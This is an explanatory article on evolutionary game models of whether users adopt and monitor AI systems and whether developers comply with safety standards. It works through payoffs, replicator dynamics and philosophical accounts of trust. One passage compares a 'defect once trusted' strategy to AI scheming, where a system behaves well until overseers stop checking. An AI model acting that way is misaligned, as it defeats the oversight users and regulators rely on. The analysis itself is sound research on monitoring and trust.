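# User trust in AI developers as an evolutionary game: when trust and monitoring sustain compliance

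## Users, developers and the tools of evolutionary game theory

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviour spreads through a population when individuals copy what has worked for others. Biologists developed it in the 1970s, and since about 2020 researchers centred on Teesside University in England have used it to study trust in artificial intelligence. Their models have two main groups of players. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system and how often to check on it. Developers, the companies that build and sell the systems, decide whether to bear the cost of making them safe. Each group's best choice depends on what the other group is doing, and the behaviour of both groups keeps changing.

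A freight company might hand its customs paperwork every week to an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks largely by itself. The forms come back filled in and mostly look right, but the company cannot see whether the developer tested the agent for inventing tariff codes and leaking client data or skipped those tests to release it a month earlier.

Published records would not help the freight company much. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which covers 30 agents as of the end of 2025, developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them, and 23 had no information on third-party testing. *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), in China Economic Review, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese companies. It found published safety results for 31,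 only nine of which had them by launch day. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large developers on openness, found that the average had dropped from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, though the comparison is rough because the index also changed some of its questions and added new companies. A company may also test in private and publish nothing, so the freight company cannot tell a careful developer that publishes nothing from a careless one.

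### Two decisions and what they pay

The freight company chooses each week whether to use the agent and whether to spend an afternoon checking it. The developer chooses either to comply, which means building the system to the required safety standard, or to cut corners. Bashir, Song and colleagues assign payoffs to these choices in *Trust or Check?* (2026).

A user who adopts a safe system gains b_u per round, and the developer earns b_c from the adoption. Compliance costs the developer c whether or not the user adopts the system. An unsafe system gives the user μb_u, where μ is at most 1 and a negative μ means harm. A developer whose unsafe system is in use pays a fine v. Each check costs the user ε. The relationship lasts r rounds, and all payoffs are averages per round. The default values are b_u = b_c = 4, c = 0.5, μ = −0.2 and r = 10, while v and ε vary. These defaults are assumed, not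 measured in a market. They make the cost of compliance an eighth of what the developer earns from adoption, and the harm from an unsafe system a fifth of the benefit from a safe one.

If users never check, and either always adopt or never do, the payoffs are these:

| | Developer complies | Developer cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **User adopts** | User: b_u = 4. Developer: b_c − c = 3.5 | User: μb_u = −0.8. Developer: b_c − v = 4 − v |
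| **User stays away** | User: 0. Developer: −c = −0.5 | User: 0. Developer: 0 |

The number of rounds matters only when users check. If a user checks after the first round, finds that the developer cut corners and leaves, the developer makes one sale out of a possible ten, so its average payoff drops from 4 − v to (4 − v)/10. With a fine of 1, the average is 0.3, compared with 3.5 for complying. The four-cell version without checking is enough to show how the mathematics works.

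### Copying in place of calculation

Classical game theory would treat the freight company and the developer as perfect reasoners, which demands a lot of them. To decide whether checking is worthwhile, the company has to guess how often developers cut corners. That depends on how often developers expect users to check, which in turn depends on what users believe about developers. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give this kind of regress as a reason to doubt full rationality even in simple games.

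The evolutionary approach, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in biology, does not require players to reason strategically. Successful types spread in the biological version by leaving more offspring, and in the cultural version because people imitate those who are doing better. A freight company can choose an AI agent by asking a competitor which one it uses and how that has gone, without a theory of what developers believe. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) justify their model in *Trust AI Regulation?* in much the same way, arguing that social learning lets the modeller avoid assuming that everyone is fully rational and fully informed.

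There is another advantage, which I think matters more for this subject than the psychological one.

With a large enough fine, the table has two outcomes in which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone: a safe system that people use, and an unsafe system that nobody uses. Rational analysis identifies both outcomes but does not determine which will occur. A model of how choices change over time can predict the outcome from a given starting point.

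Evolutionary game theory fits developers less well than users. Thousands of firms can copy one another's choice of software, but only a few companies train the largest models. The AI Agent Index found that most of its agents run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) favour these methods, but in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* they describe such models as often highly stylised. The results are better evidence of whether incentives raise or lower compliance than of what share of a market will comply.

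### One step of the replicator equation

The standard description of copying in a very large population is the replicator equation. Taylor and Jonker proposed it in 1978 and Schuster and Sigmund gave it its name in 1983, according to *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026). For each strategy i in a group,

dx_i/dt = x_i × (f_i − f̄)

where x_i is the share of the group using the strategy, f_i is what the strategy earns and f̄ is the group's average. A strategy that beats the average grows, and one with no followers left never comes back. With two populations there is one such set of equations for users and another for developers. The sets interlock, because users earn their payoffs from developers and developers from users.

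Suppose the fine is 1, 60% of users adopt and 30% of developers comply. An adopter meets a compliant developer three times in ten and earns 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−0.8) = 0.64 on average. Users who don't adopt earn nothing, so the average over all users is 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384. Adoption therefore grows at a rate of 0.6 × (0.64 − 0.384), or about 0.154 per unit of time.

Among developers, complying earns 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 1.9, and cutting corners earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The average is 0.3 × 1.9 + 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.83, so compliance grows at 0.3 × (1.9 − 1.83) = 0.021. After a tenth of a time unit, adoption has risen from 60% to about 61.5% and compliance from 30% to about 30.2%. These changes shift the payoffs slightly, so a computer repeats the calculation from the new values thousands of times.

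If the fine is 0.1 instead, a developer still earns 1.9 by complying but earns 0.6 × 3.9 = 2.34 by cutting corners, so compliance shrinks even while adoption grows.

When a group has only two strategies, the equation simplifies. Alalawi and colleagues show that the growth rate becomes x(1 − x) times the payoff difference between the two. Writing x for the share of adopters and α for the share of compliant developers, the game in the table reduces to

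dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4.8α − 0.8)

dα/dt = α(1 − α)(vx − 0.5)

### Stable states, saddles and cycles

A square map can represent these two equations, with adoption increasing from left to right and compliance from bottom to top. Each point is a state of the market, and the equations give it an arrow that shows how the state changes next. The state stays the same wherever the arrow has zero length.

A rest point is *stable* if a market that starts close to it stays close. If nearby markets also move to it over time, it is an *attractor*, and the starting points that lead to it are its *basin of attraction*. With a fine of 1, the map has two attractors: the top right corner, where everyone uses safe systems, and the bottom left corner, where developers cut corners and nobody buys.

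A rest point lies between them at 50% adoption and one-sixth compliance, where both payoff differences are zero. It is a *saddle*, which means that the arrows lead toward it from two sides and away from it on the other two. A dividing line runs through it from the top left corner of the map to the bottom right. Under the same fine and costs, the market with 60% adoption and 30% compliance starts above the line and ends in safe use, while one with 30% adoption and 10% compliance starts below it and collapses.

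A *closed cycle* needs a different game, such as one in which buyers can check and sellers can cheat. While few buyers check, cheating is profitable and honesty falls. Checking then becomes worthwhile and spreads, which makes honesty profitable again. Once most sellers are honest, buyers stop checking. On a map with the share of buyers who check on the horizontal axis and the share of honest sellers on the vertical axis, the market moves anticlockwise around a central rest point and returns to where it began. Nothing draws it inwards, so a small shock moves it onto a different loop.

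Szabó and Fáth's review *Evolutionary games on graphs* classifies the dynamics of games between two groups with two options each. Apart from borderline cases, the dynamics have a saddle, a centre with loops around it, or a single corner that attracts everything. The review also reports, more generally, that no state in which both groups mix all their strategies can be an attractor in the two-population replicator equation. A market in this four-cell game therefore cannot converge on a mix such as 80% compliance and 50% adoption.

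### Noisy copying in finite populations

The replicator equation leaves out luck. With a hundred users instead of infinitely many, a good strategy can die out because the two people who tried it happened to copy someone else. To include this, modellers pick an individual at random, show them another member of their own group, and let them switch with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference))

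where the difference is the other person's payoff minus their own. The number β, the strength of selection, sets how closely people attend to payoffs. At β = 0 they toss a coin. At very large β they always copy the better performer. Bashir and colleagues use β = 0.1 and populations of 100, which makes for quite noisy copying: a user who earns 0 and meets an adopter earning 0.64 switches with probability 0.516. At β = 10 the figure would be 0.998.

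Such a slight bias still adds up. Suppose that all developers comply, no user adopts, and then one user tries the system. The chance that adoption spreads from her to all 100 is its *fixation probability*, and Traulsen and Hauert derive it as follows. Let φ(j) be the chance of a complete takeover once j users have adopted. One round of copying moves j up by one, down by one or not at all, and φ(j) has to equal the average of the chances after that round. Rearranging gives

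φ(j+1) − φ(j) = γ × [φ(j) − φ(j−1)]

where γ is the probability of a step down divided by that of a step up. Each increment is thus γ times the one before. Since φ(0) = 0 and φ(100) = 1, the increments add up to 1, and the first of them must be

φ(1) = 1 / (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹⁹)

Under the imitation rule, γ = exp(−β × the newcomer's payoff advantage). It is constant here because a user's payoff depends on developers, not on other users. In games within a single population, γ varies with j, and products of different γs replace the powers. With no advantage, γ is 1 and the newcomer succeeds by chance one time in 100. Our adopter has an advantage of 4, so γ is about 0.67 and she succeeds about one time in three. If all developers cut corners, she has a disadvantage of 0.8, and her chance of success falls to roughly one in 36,000.

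Users and developers also occasionally switch to a random strategy, so rarely that each new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. The market then spends almost all its time in one of the four cells of the table, and it moves between neighbouring cells in proportion to the fixation probabilities. The long-run share of time it spends in each cell is the *stationary distribution*. With a fine of 1, the formulas give about 60% of the time in safe use and 40% in the state where developers cut corners and nobody buys. The other two cells together get about 0.2%. With a fine of 0.1, the market spends about 99% of its time in the state where developers cut corners and nobody buys.

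The stationary distribution is a good guide to which state the incentives favour, but a poor guide to a young market's first five years, because a market can take a very long time to leave a state it is stuck in. In a market where developers build unsafe systems and users don't use them, a lone developer who begins to comply has about a 1 in 2,900 chance of converting the other developers.

### From the trust game to AI

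These models descend from a laboratory experiment with money. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, gave pairs of anonymous players $10 each. The first player could send any part of it to the second, the experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the second could return as much or as little as he liked. They played only once, so neither had a reputation to protect. A selfish second player would keep everything, and a first player who expected that would send nothing. But 30 of the 32 first players sent something; the average amount sent was $5.16, and the average return was about 50 cents less, according to EconPort's teaching page on the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, studied repeated dealings with machines and treated trust as checking a partner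 less often after a good record. Alalawi and colleagues equated trust with adopting the system and added regulators as a third population with its own interests. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) again treated trust as reduced checking between equals, and Bashir and colleagues applied that definition to users and developers, who face different choices and risks.

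## Trust as adoption: when using an unchecked system is worth the risk

Under the simplest definition of trust in this field, which is based only on what users do, a user trusts a developer if she adopts its system without checking it. Alalawi and colleagues use this definition. It doesn't account for users who adopt a system and keep checking it, but it lets us work out exactly when trust is worth the risk.

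### How many developers have to comply

Suppose that the freight company cannot tell one developer from another, and that a share α of them comply. If it adopts an agent, it gets b_u with probability α and μb_u otherwise. If it stays away, it gets nothing. Adopting is better on average when

αb_u + (1 − α)μb_u > 0

The benefit b_u cancels, and rearranging leaves

α > −μ / (1 − μ)

With the default μ of −0.2, the threshold is 0.2/1.2, or 1/6, so adoption is worthwhile even if four developers in five cut corners. The threshold is this low because the assumed harm is mild. If a bad agent cost the company as much as a good one saved it, more than half of developers would have to comply. If it cost nine times as much, perhaps by leaking a client's trade secrets, the threshold would be 90%. When μ is positive, even an unsafe agent is better than none, so the company should adopt one whether or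 not developers comply.

The threshold also depends on the alternative. If a human customs broker would leave the company better off by 1 per round, then 4α − 0.8(1 − α) has to exceed 1, and the threshold rises from about 17% to 37.5%.

This condition is much older than the AI models. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a yearbook article from 1981/82, compared placing trust to placing a bet. Let P be the chance that the other party is trustworthy, G the gain if so and L the loss if not. Someone with no particular liking or dislike for risk should trust when

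P / (1 − P) > L / G

Substituting α for P, b_u for G and −μb_u for L gives α/(1 − α) > −μ, which is equivalent to the adoption threshold. At the default values, the odds of meeting a compliant developer need only be better than 1 to 5. The usual reference for the condition is Coleman's *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), which has a chapter on relations of trust.

In one of Coleman's examples, a Norwegian shipowner called a London merchant banker because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. The banker arranged the payment within minutes, with no contract. His possible gain was future business, whose value was harder to estimate than the possible loss. If that business was worth £2,000, the possible loss was a hundred times the gain, and he needed to be more than 99% sure of the shipowner. Coleman argues that the banker wanted information because it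 would move his estimate of P well away from the point where the decision could go either way.

Coleman's P is a belief about one person, but users in the evolutionary game need no opinion about α, the share of developers who comply. If more than a sixth of developers comply, adopters do better on average than those who stay away, and others copy them. This works only if the copiers can see the harm. If customs fines arrive three years late, a competitor sees an agent that saves money and copies a choice that may be a bad one. Relying on beliefs is also risky, because the person asking for trust can manipulate them. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing use stories to make the downside of recruiting friends and family look like a benefit, so that recruits apply Coleman's condition correctly but to the wrong numbers.

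### What makes developers comply

If a share x of users adopt, a compliant developer earns xb_c − c. A developer that cuts corners earns x(b_c − v), because fines fall only on systems in use. The gain from complying is the difference:

vx − c

The developer's revenue b_c drops out because users who never check buy as readily from a careless developer as from a careful one. Only the fine gives developers a reason to comply, and that incentive grows with adoption. With a compliance cost of 0.5 and a fine of 1, complying is more profitable once more than half of users adopt. With a fine of 5, the threshold falls to a tenth. If no one adopts, no fine is large enough to make complying worthwhile. The fine v is an average over all unsafe systems in use, so an authority that catches one offender in four has to charge each one it catches 4v.

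A state in which all users do one thing and all developers do one thing is stable if anyone who tries something else does worse. The table of payoffs has four such states to test:

- **Nobody adopts and developers cut corners.** A developer that starts to comply loses c. A user who starts to adopt gets μb_u, so this state is stable when μ is negative.
- **Everyone adopts and developers cut corners.** A user who leaves gives up μb_u, and a developer that starts to comply saves v and spends c. The state is stable when μ is positive and v is below c.
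- **Everyone adopts and developers comply.** A user who leaves loses b_u. A developer that cuts corners saves c and pays v, so the state is stable when v is above c.
- **Nobody adopts and developers comply.** Users gain by adopting and developers gain by cutting corners, so this state is never stable.

Bashir and colleagues find the same three stable states, under the same conditions, in a larger game that includes users who check. Without checking, the long-run outcomes are as follows:

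| | Fine below the cost of compliance | Fine above the cost of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe systems still help users (μ > 0)** | Everyone uses unsafe systems | Everyone uses safe systems |
| **Unsafe systems harm users (μ < 0)** | Unsafe systems that nobody uses | Safe use or no use, depending on the start |

The top left cell shows that high adoption doesn't mean systems are safe. At μ = 0.2, adoption is 100%, even though a user gets 0.8 from an unsafe system and would get 4 from a safe one. Each developer saves 0.5 by skipping safety, while its user loses 3.2.

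The fine works better when the product is less harmful. If unsafe systems are still worth using, users stay, the fine keeps applying, and any fine above c eventually makes every developer comply. But if unsafe systems do harm, users leave and the fine no longer applies. Fining developers for building an unsafe system, whether or not anyone used it, would remove this problem. The gain from complying would be v − c at every level of adoption, so the state with no users and unsafe systems would no longer be stable. Inspection before sale is closer to such a rule than compensation after an accident is.

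### Which markets recover

The bottom right cell is the hard case because it has two possible outcomes, separated by a saddle point. The saddle lies at x = c/v and α = −μ/(1 − μ). With a fine of 1, this is the familiar point at 50% adoption and one-sixth compliance. If adoption and compliance both rise a little from there, the extra users make compliance worthwhile and the extra compliance makes adoption worthwhile, so both keep rising. If both fall, they keep falling. If one rises while the other falls in the right proportion, the market returns to the saddle.

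The eigenvalues of the equations, which are the rates at which small deviations grow or shrink near the point, confirm this. They are

±√( b_u × c × (1 − c/v) × (−μ)/(1 − μ) )

or about ±0.41 at these values. One positive and one negative rate make a saddle. Bashir and colleagues list conditions under which this point could be stable, but the eigenvalues in their own appendix have opposite signs whenever μ is negative and v is above c, and the point lies inside the map only then.

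In this game it is possible to find the whole dividing line between the two basins. Dividing one equation of motion by the other and integrating gives

4x(1 − x) = (6α)^1.6 × (1.2 × (1 − α))^8

where x is above one half if α is below 1/6, and below one half if α is above it. For a given level of compliance, the line gives the adoption that a market needs in order to end in safe use:

| Developers who comply at the start | Adoption needed |
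|---|---|
| 5% | 88% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 16.7% | 50% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 2.5% |

About a fifth of all starting points lead to collapse. A higher fine reduces that share but doesn't eliminate it. With a fine of 5, a market that starts with 10% compliance needs about 17% adoption to avoid collapse, instead of 71%.

The early direction of a market near the line can be misleading. In a market where 30% of users adopt and 30% of developers comply, users gain by adopting, so adoption grows. At first, too few users have adopted for the fine to outweigh the cost of compliance, and compliance falls to just under 27%. By then half the users have adopted, which is enough for the fine to outweigh that cost, so compliance rises and the market ends in safe use.

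A second market starts with 60% adoption and 10% compliance. Developers do better at first by complying, so compliance rises slightly, to about 10.6%. But adopters are losing money and leaving. Once adoption falls below half, compliance falls too, and the market ends with unsafe systems that nobody uses. An observer who looked only at developers early on would have judged this market the healthier of the two, because compliance was rising.

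These results depend on both models' assumption that users and developers copy one another at comparable speeds. If users reacted at a tenth of the speed, the second market would survive because its users would stay long enough for developers to respond, but the first would collapse because users would arrive too late. Multi-year contracts could therefore help or hurt, depending on where a market starts.

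### Adopting without trusting

Defining trust as adoption gives odd results in some ordinary cases. A clerk whose employer orders her to use the customs agent has adopted it, though she may think it dangerous. She would not count as trusting it on Coleman's account, which describes trust as voluntarily putting resources at someone else's disposal, because her employer made that choice. It also matters who suffers when the forms are wrong. If the employer keeps the savings and the clerk takes the blame, μ may be positive for the employer while the clerk faces only the harm. The employer will then adopt the agent regardless of the share of developers who are careful.

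A user with no alternative is in a similar position. Suppose the customs office stops taking paper forms, only one agent can file electronic ones, and being unable to file costs the company 2 per round. Using an agent that is certain to be unsafe costs only 0.8, so the company adopts it even if α is zero. If every user is in this position, the market behaves as if μ were positive, and a low fine leads all of them to use unsafe systems, which is complete trust by the definition.

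The words "without checking" exclude a user who adopts the agent but reviews every form it fills in, although a survey of how many firms use AI would count her as trusting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* treats it as an open question whether monitoring beyond some threshold rules out trust. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, takes the firmer position that someone who micromanages and never defers does not trust. The definition also leaves out a company that has every confidence in a developer but doesn't use the agent because it has no customs forms to fill in.

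*Disentangling trust from cooperation* argues that this kind of mismatch is a general problem. Economists and computer scientists have often equated trust with the cooperative act in a game, which confuses an outcome with one of its causes. If trust is defined as cooperation, nobody can test whether trust increases cooperation. Bashir and colleagues object to earlier models of AI governance for the same reason, since trust influences whether people adopt a system but is not the same as adopting it. Defining trust as a state of mind would separate it from the behaviour it influences, but observers cannot reliably read that state in people or in language models. Researchers therefore look for some other behaviour to measure, such as how often users check.

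The best argument for defining trust as adoption is that developers are paid for adoption and exposed to fines through it. The expression vx − c includes only the number of users, so a frightened clerk counts as much as an enthusiast. That number is enough to predict what developers do when nobody checks.

Defining trust as adoption is not enough to predict what happens when confidence drops, because the enthusiast may leave but the clerk cannot. The definition may also make trust look better than it is, because in this game every additional adopter strengthens developers' incentive to comply. In the market with 10% compliance, an advertising campaign that raised adoption from 60% to 75% would push the market over the dividing line into safe use, even though each adopter would at first lose 0.32 per round. But when some users do check, persuading one of them to stop checking weakens the pressure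 on developers. Concluding from the simple game that governments should encourage people to trust AI therefore relies on its assumption that no user ever checks.

### Trust, reliance and companies

Philosophers have a different reason for not calling adoption trust. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), considers a local shop where someone has poisoned the food on the shelves. People with nowhere else to shop keep buying there, but are now suspicious. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. These customers may rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits. To trust him is to depend on his good will, in this case his wish that his customers not come to harm.

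The difference between relying on someone and trusting them shows when that person doesn't do what was expected. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed but not let down, because he had never undertaken to tell them the time. Many later philosophers took Baier to mean that every breach of trust is a betrayal, but *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that she allowed for the milder case of being let down.

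By Baier's standard, the game contains no trust. Its developers comply when vx is greater than c, just as the shopkeeper takes precautions to protect his profits, and users rely on that self-interest or on luck.

Whether a company can offer more than reliability is disputed. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Hawley doubts that we need the idea of a trustworthy organisation. Trustworthiness in a person is a virtue, and we resent its absence, but she argues that we lose little by speaking only of an organisation's reliability. She compares an organisation's public statements to the readings of a complicated machine. We can hold the people who design and maintain the machine responsible for its accuracy without supposing that the machine has given us its word, and we can resent them if the readings are false, even without knowing their names.

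Bennett accepts much of this. He grants that anger at an oil company after a spill may not be like anger at a person, since incompetence or cost-cutting is rarely a personal slight. But he thinks trust can rest on commitments instead of good will. On his account, trusting a company means being confident that a commitment will move it to act. Someone who dislikes the profit motive might rely on drug firms to produce a vaccine quickly, because profit drives them to, but not trust them. The commitments need not belong to particular employees, because we can remain confident in an institution when its staff change, or doubt a dysfunctional one whose staff we admire.

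Bennett argues persuasively that trusting a developer makes sense, since companies do sign contracts, adopt policies and sometimes act on them to their own disadvantage. The argument leaves open how often a developer deserves that trust.

To add such a commitment to the game, suppose that cutting corners lowers a committed developer's payoff by an extra amount k, because its managers would be ashamed of it. Its gain from complying becomes vx + k − c. With a fine of 1 and k = 0.3, it complies once a fifth of users have adopted, whereas an uncommitted developer complies only once half have. If k is above 0.5, it complies even with no users, so a market made up of such developers could not stay stuck with unsafe systems that nobody uses.

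Competition may weaken this commitment. Developers that copy their most profitable rivals can see the 0.5 a rival saves by cutting corners, but not the shame of doing so. Commitment then survives only in firms that consider more than profit when choosing whom to copy.

Why a developer complies matters most to a user when incentives change. If the government cuts the fine from 1 to 0.4, a developer that complied out of fear will stop, while one with k above 0.5 will continue. Before the cut, the two behave identically when most users adopt, so a user can't tell from a spotless record which kind of developer she has.

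## Trust as reduced monitoring

If the first few weeks of customs forms turn out to be correct, the freight company can start reviewing the forms from only one week in four, even though it cannot tell from the record why its developer complies. In their model of repeated dealings, Han and colleagues treat trust as checking a partner less often because the partner's record so far is good.

Under this definition, a company that uses the agent but has never reviewed a form doesn't count as trusting it, though it would if trust meant adoption. The company would behave the same whatever the forms contained. An observer needs only a log of who checked what and when to apply the definition.

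### From Luhmann to anti-monitoring

The underlying idea comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's *Trust and Power* (1979). *Disentangling trust from cooperation* summarizes it as the idea that people use trust as a shortcut to avoid estimating the likelihood of every possible outcome before they deal with someone. They save time and effort but accept some risk of exploitation.

Luhmann's shortcut saves thinking in general, but later writers narrowed the idea to saving supervision. In 2010 the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, writing about artificial agents that delegate tasks to one another, described trustworthiness as a guarantee that the other agent will act as expected "without any supervision". *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) explains that such trust is efficient because the agent that delegates neither performs the task itself nor has to watch someone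 else perform it. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, also writing in 2010, defined monitoring as an action "aimed at ascertaining whether another action has been successfully executed", and held that trust in the strict sense is antagonistic to monitoring.

Ferrario and colleagues also separate the behaviour from the belief behind it. They call willingness to rely on someone without gathering further information about them *simple trust*, and the belief that they are trustworthy *reflective trust*. A clerk who approves forms without checking them because it is late on a Friday shows only simple trust. An inspector who thinks highly of the developer but is legally required to open every file has only reflective trust. Ferrario and colleagues call trust that combines the two *paradigmatic*.

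Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, call this family of accounts "trust as anti-monitoring" and apply it to how much a medical AI system needs monitoring while in use. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats trust as a measure of how efficiently someone relies on a system, given how much she monitors it and the gain she expects, so that any reliance involves at least some trust.

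The evolutionary models require much less than this. They need only simple trust, which depends on whether the partner's record meets a condition rather than on a belief.

### Two strategies for a long relationship

Han and colleagues study the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns R = 1 if both cooperate and P = 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns T = 2 and leaves the cooperator with S = −1. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does, but over many rounds a player can choose whether to cooperate based on how her partner has behaved. In the example of a shop's AI sales assistant, the assistant cooperates by recommending what suits the customer and defects by pushing an expensive warranty. The customer cooperates by continuing to use the assistant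 and defects by asking for a human.

Tit-for-tat players cooperate first and then copy their partner's previous move. They have to know what that move was, and most earlier models assumed that finding out didn't reduce their payoff. Han and colleagues subtract ε from their payoff in every round for checking. A shopper can count her change in seconds, but finding out whether an assistant's advice served her or the shop takes much longer.

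A player who uses *trust after a good record* proceeds as follows:

1. She starts with tit-for-tat and checks every round.
2. She keeps a score, which is the number of times her partner has cooperated minus the number of times he has defected.
3. When the score reaches θ, she cooperates unconditionally and checks each round only with probability p.
4. If a check reveals that he defected, she returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the relationship.

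A player who uses *defect once trusted* cooperates for the first θ rounds, as a truster would, and then defects in every remaining round. In the model, he knows θ exactly. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for trusters, since a real seller would have to use resources to learn when a customer stops monitoring. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* compares this strategy to scheming, in which an AI system behaves well until its overseers relax and then pursues its own aims.

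The other two strategies are to cooperate always and to defect always, and neither involves any checking.

At the default settings of 50 rounds, θ = 3, p = 0.25 and ε = 0.25, a tit-for-tat player with a cooperative partner loses 12.5 of the 50 she earns to checking. A truster checks about 15 times and loses 3.7. If each round is a week, the truster checks in each of the first three weeks and then about once a month.

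### When trusters prevail

Han and colleagues simulate noisy copying among 100 players, with β = 0.1, and measure a strategy's success by its share of the stationary distribution.

The cost of checking, ε, matters most. When checks are free, tit-for-tat and trust after a good record do about equally well, and the population uses one or the other most of the time. As ε rises, tit-for-tat becomes much less common, but trust after a good record remains the most common strategy until ε reaches about 0.3, roughly a third of what a round of mutual cooperation earns. Above that, the population mostly defects.

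Trusters fail when checking costs are high, partly because the model makes them keep checking partners who always defect. They lose 1 in the first round and never cooperate with that partner again, but they still bear the cost of a check in every later round. At the default settings, they lose an average of 0.27 per round, of which 0.25 comes from checks made after they have stopped cooperating. The user-developer version adds a strategy that avoids most of this unnecessary cost.

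Trusters are also vulnerable to players who always cooperate and never check. In a population of trusters, such a player earns 1 per round, while the trusters earn 0.926. By the formula for fixation probabilities, a lone unconditional cooperator takes over about 1.4% of the time, barely more often than by luck. But once everyone cooperates unconditionally, a single defector takes over about 10% of the time.

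Longer relationships help trusters, because the first few rounds of checking and any rounds lost to an exploiter make up a smaller share of the total. Han and colleagues also vary the stakes by multiplying the four payoffs while holding ε fixed. In relationships of 20 rounds, defectors prevail when the stakes are a tenth of the default, because checking then costs more than cooperation is worth. Trusters do best at intermediate stakes. At a thousand times the default, nearly everyone cooperates until trusted and then defects. With 50 or 100 rounds, trusters remain the most common type over a much wider range of stakes.

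Part of the high-stakes result comes from how the model represents copying, so the result alone doesn't show that people should avoid trusting a chatbot with a million-dollar transaction. Multiplying the payoffs also multiplies the payoff differences that players respond to when they decide whether to copy someone. At the default stakes, an exploiter who compares himself with a lone truster copies her about 49% of the time, even though she is doing worse. At a thousand times those stakes, the chance is about two in a billion, so trusters have almost no chance of spreading in a population of exploiters. Real firms probably don't respond to payoff differences that precisely, even when a lot of money is involved.

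Han and colleagues find that a population cooperates more when both trust-based strategies are available than when players can choose only between tit-for-tat, always cooperating and always defecting. This holds at every combination of stakes and game length they tried, and the gain is largest where checking lowers payoffs enough to make tit-for-tat do badly. The comparison is slightly biased against trust, because players choosing at random would pick a cooperative strategy 60% of the time from the larger set and 67% of the time from the smaller one. The main results also hold with the threshold θ raised to 5 or 10.

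### How much trust is too much

All of these results assume that trusters check a quarter of the time after the first three rounds. Suppose that a truster has met an exploiter, and he has just begun to defect. She loses the first round after the threshold for certain. She loses the next one only if she didn't check, which has probability 1 − p, and the one after that with probability (1 − p)². Adding these up over the remaining r − θ rounds gives the expected number of rounds in which he exploits her:

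(1 − (1 − p)^(r−θ)) / p

With 50 rounds and θ = 3, the average loss is 4.0 rounds at p = 0.25 and 21.3 rounds at p = 0.04. If each round is a week, a company that checks about once a month loses about a month, and one that checks about twice a year loses about five months.

These numbers determine what trusters and exploiters earn from each other. At p = 0.25, a truster who meets an exploiter earns 2.25 in the first three rounds after paying for her checks. She then loses 4 while he exploits her, and spends 10.75 on checks in the 43 rounds that are left. The total is −12.5, or −0.25 per round. The exploiter earns the same 2.25 at first, and then 2 in each of four rounds, for an average of 0.205. The same calculation for each pairing gives these averages per round:

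| | p = 0.25 | p = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Truster with truster | 0.926 | 0.976 |
| Truster with exploiter | −0.250 | −0.510 |
| Exploiter with truster | 0.205 | 0.898 |
| Exploiter with exploiter | 0.045 | 0.045 |

At both values of p, trusters and exploiters each do better than the other in a population of their own type. The *risk-dominant* strategy is the one that earns more against a partner who is equally likely to be of either type. At p = 0.25, this is the truster, which averages 0.338 to the exploiter's 0.125. At p = 0.04, it is the exploiter, which averages 0.472 to the truster's 0.233.

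Risk dominance largely determines which strategy replaces the other when copying is noisy. With 100 players, β = 0.1 and a checking rate p of 0.25, a lone truster is about eight times as likely to take over a population of exploiters as a lone exploiter is to take over a population of trusters. When p is 0.04, the lone exploiter is about twelve times as likely to succeed as the lone truster. To out-earn exploiters, trusters need to make up 29% of the population when p is 0.25 and 88% when p is 0.04.

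The changeover happens when p is about 0.078, or about one check every 13 rounds. When p is below about 0.035, exploiting yields a higher payoff even if almost everyone in the population is a truster.

Trusters would not notice the danger by looking at their own earnings. As long as everyone is honest, cutting p from 0.25 to 0.04 raises those earnings from 0.926 to 0.976.

What rate of checking would suit a single truster best? Suppose that a share q of her partners are exploiters and the rest are trusters. With an honest partner, checking costs her εp in each of the 47 rounds after the threshold, or 11.75p in all. With an exploiter, she loses about 1/p rounds. Each of those costs her a net 0.75, because she loses 1 but puts off paying 0.25 to check a known cheat. Her total cost is therefore about

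11.75p(1 − q) + 0.75q/p

and it is lowest when

p = √( 0.75q / (11.75(1 − q)) )

If half of her partners are exploiters, she should check 25% of the time, which is the default rate. If a tenth are, she should check about 8% of the time, and if a twentieth are, about 6%, which is below the rate that gives trusters the advantage. It makes sense for each player to check less, but when they all do, exploiters can return. The published models cannot show this because they fix p and θ in advance instead of letting players copy those too.

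The simulations match the arithmetic. At any positive cost of checking, Han and colleagues find that trusters are most common at an intermediate p. If trusters check too rarely, the most successful strategy is tit-for-tat when the cost is low, defecting once trusted when it is intermediate, and always defecting when it is high. When the cost is low, careless trusters reduce cooperation because exploiters gain from them and spread, whereas tit-for-tat players would have kept everyone honest at little cost.

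### Milder dilemmas and honest mistakes

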